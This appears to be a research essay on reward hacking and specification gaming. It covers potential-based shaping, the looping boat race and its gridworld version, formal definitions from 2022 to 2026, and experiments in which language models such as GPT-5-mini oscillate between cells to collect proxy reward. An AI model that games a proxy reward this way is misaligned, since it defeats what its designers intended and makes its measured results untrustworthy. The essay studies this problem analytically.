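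Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the shaping reward F for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that if F is potential-based, any policy that is best with the shaping reward is also best without it, and vice versa. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a run that starts in s₀:

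[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the first potential, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any shaping reward that isn't potential-based, there is an environment and an original reward for which adding it changes the best policy.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short line of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The designer could add a bonus of 3 for each step forward, or give the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

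| Move | Original reward | With the bonus | With the potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |

With the bonus, riding back and forth earns 1 per round trip, so an agent with unlimited time does better by never arriving. The potentials leave the original loss of 2 per round trip unchanged.

The soccer reward fails in the same way. If each touch earns 1, the robot can touch the ball, draw back and touch it again, ending where it was with an extra point. No potential-based reward allows that gain. One that gave the robot 1 for making contact would take 1 away for losing it, so repeatedly touching the ball and drawing back would earn nothing overall.

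Ng and colleagues attribute well-known "bugs" of this kind to shaping that isn't potential-based. This comes close to using the cases to test their theorem, because if the bicycle agent's shaping reward had been potential-based, the theorem couldn't have explained why the agent rode in circles.

But these cases test the theorem only on failures. The finished reward for the Lego arm wasn't potential-based either, yet the arm learned to stack the bricks. This doesn't contradict the converse, which guarantees only that such a shaping reward does harm in some environment, not necessarily the one where somebody uses it.

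Both cases were added to the master list nearly two decades later, credited to Gwern Branwen. The bicycle entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* mistakenly describes the agent as circling the goal instead of the starting point. Armstrong's list gives the right place but describes the circles as tiny. The theorem applies to both versions, because in both the agent earns reward for a ride that ends where it began.

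### A model that began with the boat race

The corrupt-reward model also preceded the master list by eleven months. Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced it in May 2017 with four examples. Only the first, the boat race, was a real incident. The others were the robot in the shower, an agent that hijacks its own reward channel, and an agent that misreads what its supervisor's actions mean.

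Most earlier work on the topic had been about agents that seize control of their reward. Everitt and colleagues wanted a single model for that problem and for more ordinary mistakes, and the boat race showed that a fairly simple system could run into the ordinary kind. They left the true reward for the race open, writing that it could depend on the boat's final position or its finishing time, according to what the designers intended.

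Everitt and colleagues used their examples to test the assumption that the observed reward never differs from the true reward by more than a small amount. They call this assumption seemingly natural, and it would have made the problem easier, but they rejected it because all four examples violate it. In the boat race, for instance, the observed reward in the lagoon is high and the true reward is 0. Any of the invented examples would also have ruled out the assumption, but the boat race showed that the violation happens in practice.

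### Rebuilding the boat race with a hidden score

Six months later, Leike and colleagues, again including Krakovna and Everitt, turned the boat race into one of their gridworlds. In a post about the project, DeepMind (2017) wrote that most technical AI safety research had been theoretical, and that the gridworlds were part of a recent shift toward empirical testing.

The boat moves around a square track with a wall in the middle. Four of the track's eight cells have arrows pointing clockwise. The boat earns 3 for entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction and loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden performance score is clockwise motion minus counterclockwise motion. The exploit is to step on and off the same arrow. The clumsy driver in the table is a hypothetical addition that wastes one step in five by steering into a wall.

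| Policy | Arrow cells entered | Proxy reward | Net clockwise steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive around the track | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Step on and off one arrow | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Drive around clumsily | 40 | 20 | 80 |

In CoastRunners, the looping boat scored more than any boat could by completing the course normally. In the gridworld, the exploit and good driving earn the same proxy reward. The proxy is therefore unhackable under the 2022 definition if the policy set contains only those two, as with GenProg's empty list. Adding the clumsy driver makes it hackable, because the proxy ranks the exploit above a boat that makes far more progress. The rebuilt race is still specification gaming, but it gives an agent less reason to cheat than the original did, because the exploit is easier to learn than good driving but earns no more reward.

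Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-based. That explains the exploit but doesn't directly provide a fix. A full lap ends where it began, so without discounting, a potential based on the boat's position would give no net reward for laps either. The designer would have to include the number of laps in the state, or reward clockwise moves and penalize counterclockwise ones, as the hidden score does.

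Leike and colleagues used the gridworld version of the anecdote to test two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, which they trained for a million steps per run. Across the gridworlds, both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from that reward. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm has any way to work out what the designer wanted.

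### The same race with language models

Researchers still use the gridworld this way. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trains small neural networks on it and records the proxy and true returns separately. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran language models on it in 50-step episodes. The prompt showed the grid and the possible actions but didn't explain the goal. In a separate experiment, they told one model to complete laps, to check whether the missing instruction explained its poor results.

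| Model | Proxy reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |

Çağatan and Zhao present one GPT-5-mini run as reward hacking. After step 36, the model began stepping back and forth between two cells, and it continued even though its reasoning mentioned the oscillation. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove around the track, did better on both measures, so the two models aren't a misranked pair.

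GPT-5-mini earned more proxy reward than the model that was told to complete laps (9.43 against 6.82) but made less progress (12.66 against 21.96). If we treat each combination of model and prompt as a policy, the averages for this pair show that the proxy is hackable, without our having to invent a policy or guess the true reward. Çağatan and Zhao had the data for this check, but they were studying how models behave, not whether a definition fits.

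Even a true reward written in code can mislead. In another of the gridworlds, the agent has to accept being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score there, but when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the cell that interrupts the agent for an item to collect and had walked into it. Leike and colleagues had already warned that the score for this gridworld was an imperfect approximation of what they wanted.

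### What the 2022 authors did with known incidents

Skalse and colleagues begin their paper with three examples of optimizing a proxy: the boat race, the evolved radio, and universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective. They also credit Krakovna and colleagues with an extensive list of examples, and mention the robot hand that blocked the camera. They then work out their definition on invented examples, including the cleaning robot, the two-state world, and an agent that moves along a line, with a true reward shaped like a bell curve and a proxy shaped like a step.

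This choice is reasonable because in a world with four policies, a reader can check every pair and nobody has to guess the true reward. But it also means that the opening examples have no effect on the definition. The radio would have been an awkward test, because the result depends on whether the circuit was required to generate its own signal. Skalse and colleagues imply that it was, since they describe the circuit as listening to nearby computers "instead of building its own" oscillator.

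One catalogued incident did influence the definition. Skalse and colleagues use a cartwheeling robot, which is on the master list as "Half Cheetah spinning", to justify counting every misranked pair. But they didn't apply the finished definition to the robot, and its reward might well have counted as unhackable if they had. The robot was rewarded for forward speed, and if the researchers who trained it wanted forward speed, the proxy and the true reward are the same.

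"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" motivates its definition with the question of when it is safe to optimize a proxy, then replaces this with an easier question, when optimizing a proxy *could* make behavior worse. A definition designed to answer the easier question has to ensure that "unhackable" means safe, which is true by definition here, but it doesn't have to classify past incidents correctly. However, the paper also presents its definition as the first formal definition of reward hacking, a term people were already using for these incidents, so it seems fair to ask how well the definition fits them.

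"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" also describes unhackability as a looser version of the older idea that two reward functions are equivalent if they rank policies in the same order, citing Ng and colleagues. The bicycle and soccer robot cases may therefore have influenced the 2022 definition more than any case on the master list did, though only through Ng and colleagues' theorem, which explains them.

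### Experiments on other cases

Pan and colleagues began with types of mistake instead of incidents. Liu and colleagues summarize this classification as having three types, which correspond to flaws in the traffic proxies. *Misweighting* gives some part of the goal too much or too little importance, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes. An *ontological* error measures the wrong quantity, such as average velocity instead of commute time. A *scope* error measures the right quantity in too small an area, such as velocity only near the merge. Starting with types of mistake let Pan and colleagues include flaws that turned out to be harmless, which they could hardly have found in a catalog of failures. None of their four environments appears in the 2024 copy of the master list.

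Laidlaw and colleagues cite the master list, alongside studies of real-world harm, as evidence that reward hacking is common. Like Pan and colleagues, they use environments that aren't on the list, although their tomato-watering task comes from the same set of gridworlds as the rebuilt boat race. They came much closer to testing their definition than Skalse and colleagues did, because they measured whether both of its conditions held in each of the five environments.

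Pan and colleagues had compared runs of trained policies and found a negative correlation between average velocity and commute time as measures of success. Laidlaw's group measured the correlation over the steps of a policy that imitates human drivers and found that it was positive. If it had been negative, their definition would have excluded a well-known example of reward hacking.

They also argue against earlier definitions by pointing to realistic cases. For example, they reject the assumption of a limited gap between the proxy and the true reward, as Everitt and colleagues had done. They object that under the 2022 definition, a proxy is unhackable only if it matches the true reward up to scaling, which hardly any real proxy does. This slightly overstates the theorem, which doesn't apply to finite policy sets and allows changes such as potential-based shaping. They consider the standard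 impractical but don't argue that it gives the wrong answer about a particular incident.

Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately exclude reversed rewards from their definition, but the master list includes the text generator, whose reward was reversed. Anyone using the list to test the definition would have to decide whether the definition or the entry was wrong. The entry seems weaker, because the system didn't exploit a loophole.

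### Definitions that respond to other definitions

The definitions published in 2026 mostly respond to earlier definitions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the 2022 definition to transition models. It opens with comparisons to mimicry in evolution, arbitrage in financial markets and speedrunning in video games, and illustrates its definition with a three-state world. It cites Ha and Schmidhuber, who reported the vanishing fireballs in Doom, as a source for the term "model exploitation".

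*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that the 2022 definition doesn't show whether a policy does any harm. It similarly objects that a definition of goal misgeneralization requires the system to receive a low true reward but doesn't formally define "low". Neither objection depends on a catalogued case. Liu and colleagues, who build on the correlated-proxy definition, introduce the problem with an imagined cleaning robot that shuts its cameras or makes new messes to clean up.

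Even recent authors who collect examples use them mainly to describe the problem. Çağatan and Zhao cite Krakovna and colleagues to show that reward hacking occurs in many environments, and they maintain a public collection of their own. Dharna and colleagues write that they want to verify the anecdotes, draw lessons from them and inform future research, but they don't mention testing formal definitions. They have also set up a repository where people can submit more anecdotes.

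### Krakovna's case for the list

The list may have been more useful than its citations indicate. In a review written around January 2020, when the list had about 50 entries, Krakovna described using it in research and to explain the problem to other people.

Krakovna wrote that people who hear about a single case often reply that the designer could just close that loophole. Fifty cases make it easier to see that this approach doesn't scale, because a loophole that seems obvious in hindsight is much less obvious when it is one of fifty. This is a good argument about foresight, since many designers working on very different tasks failed to notice a loophole until a system had used it.

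The catalog is a weaker argument against patching. Its loopholes come from dozens of different tasks, so they don't show that any one reward has many of them, and designers did fix several of the listed cases. The 2022 theorem is a stronger argument because it shows that, over all stochastic policies, a patched reward is still hackable unless the patch makes it trivial or equivalent to the true reward. But the theorem also covers misranked pairs of policies that no training run would ever reach, whereas real systems found every loophole in the catalog.

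Comparing the catalogued cases helped Krakovna separate reward gaming, where the reward is badly designed, from reward tampering, where it is badly implemented. The 2017 model had put both under the same corruption function. The comparison also showed that no real case had yet involved an agent taking control of its reward channel.

Krakovna also co-authored the gridworlds paper and the 2019 paper on reward tampering, so the list may have influenced some formal work without being cited. That case is harder to make for the 2022 and correlated-proxy definitions, which came from other researchers. Skalse and colleagues cite OpenAI's original post for the boat race, so they could have used the example even if nobody had compiled a list. Laidlaw and colleagues write that the lack of a good definition had held back work on preventing reward hacking. Neither group credits a catalog with prompting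 its definition.
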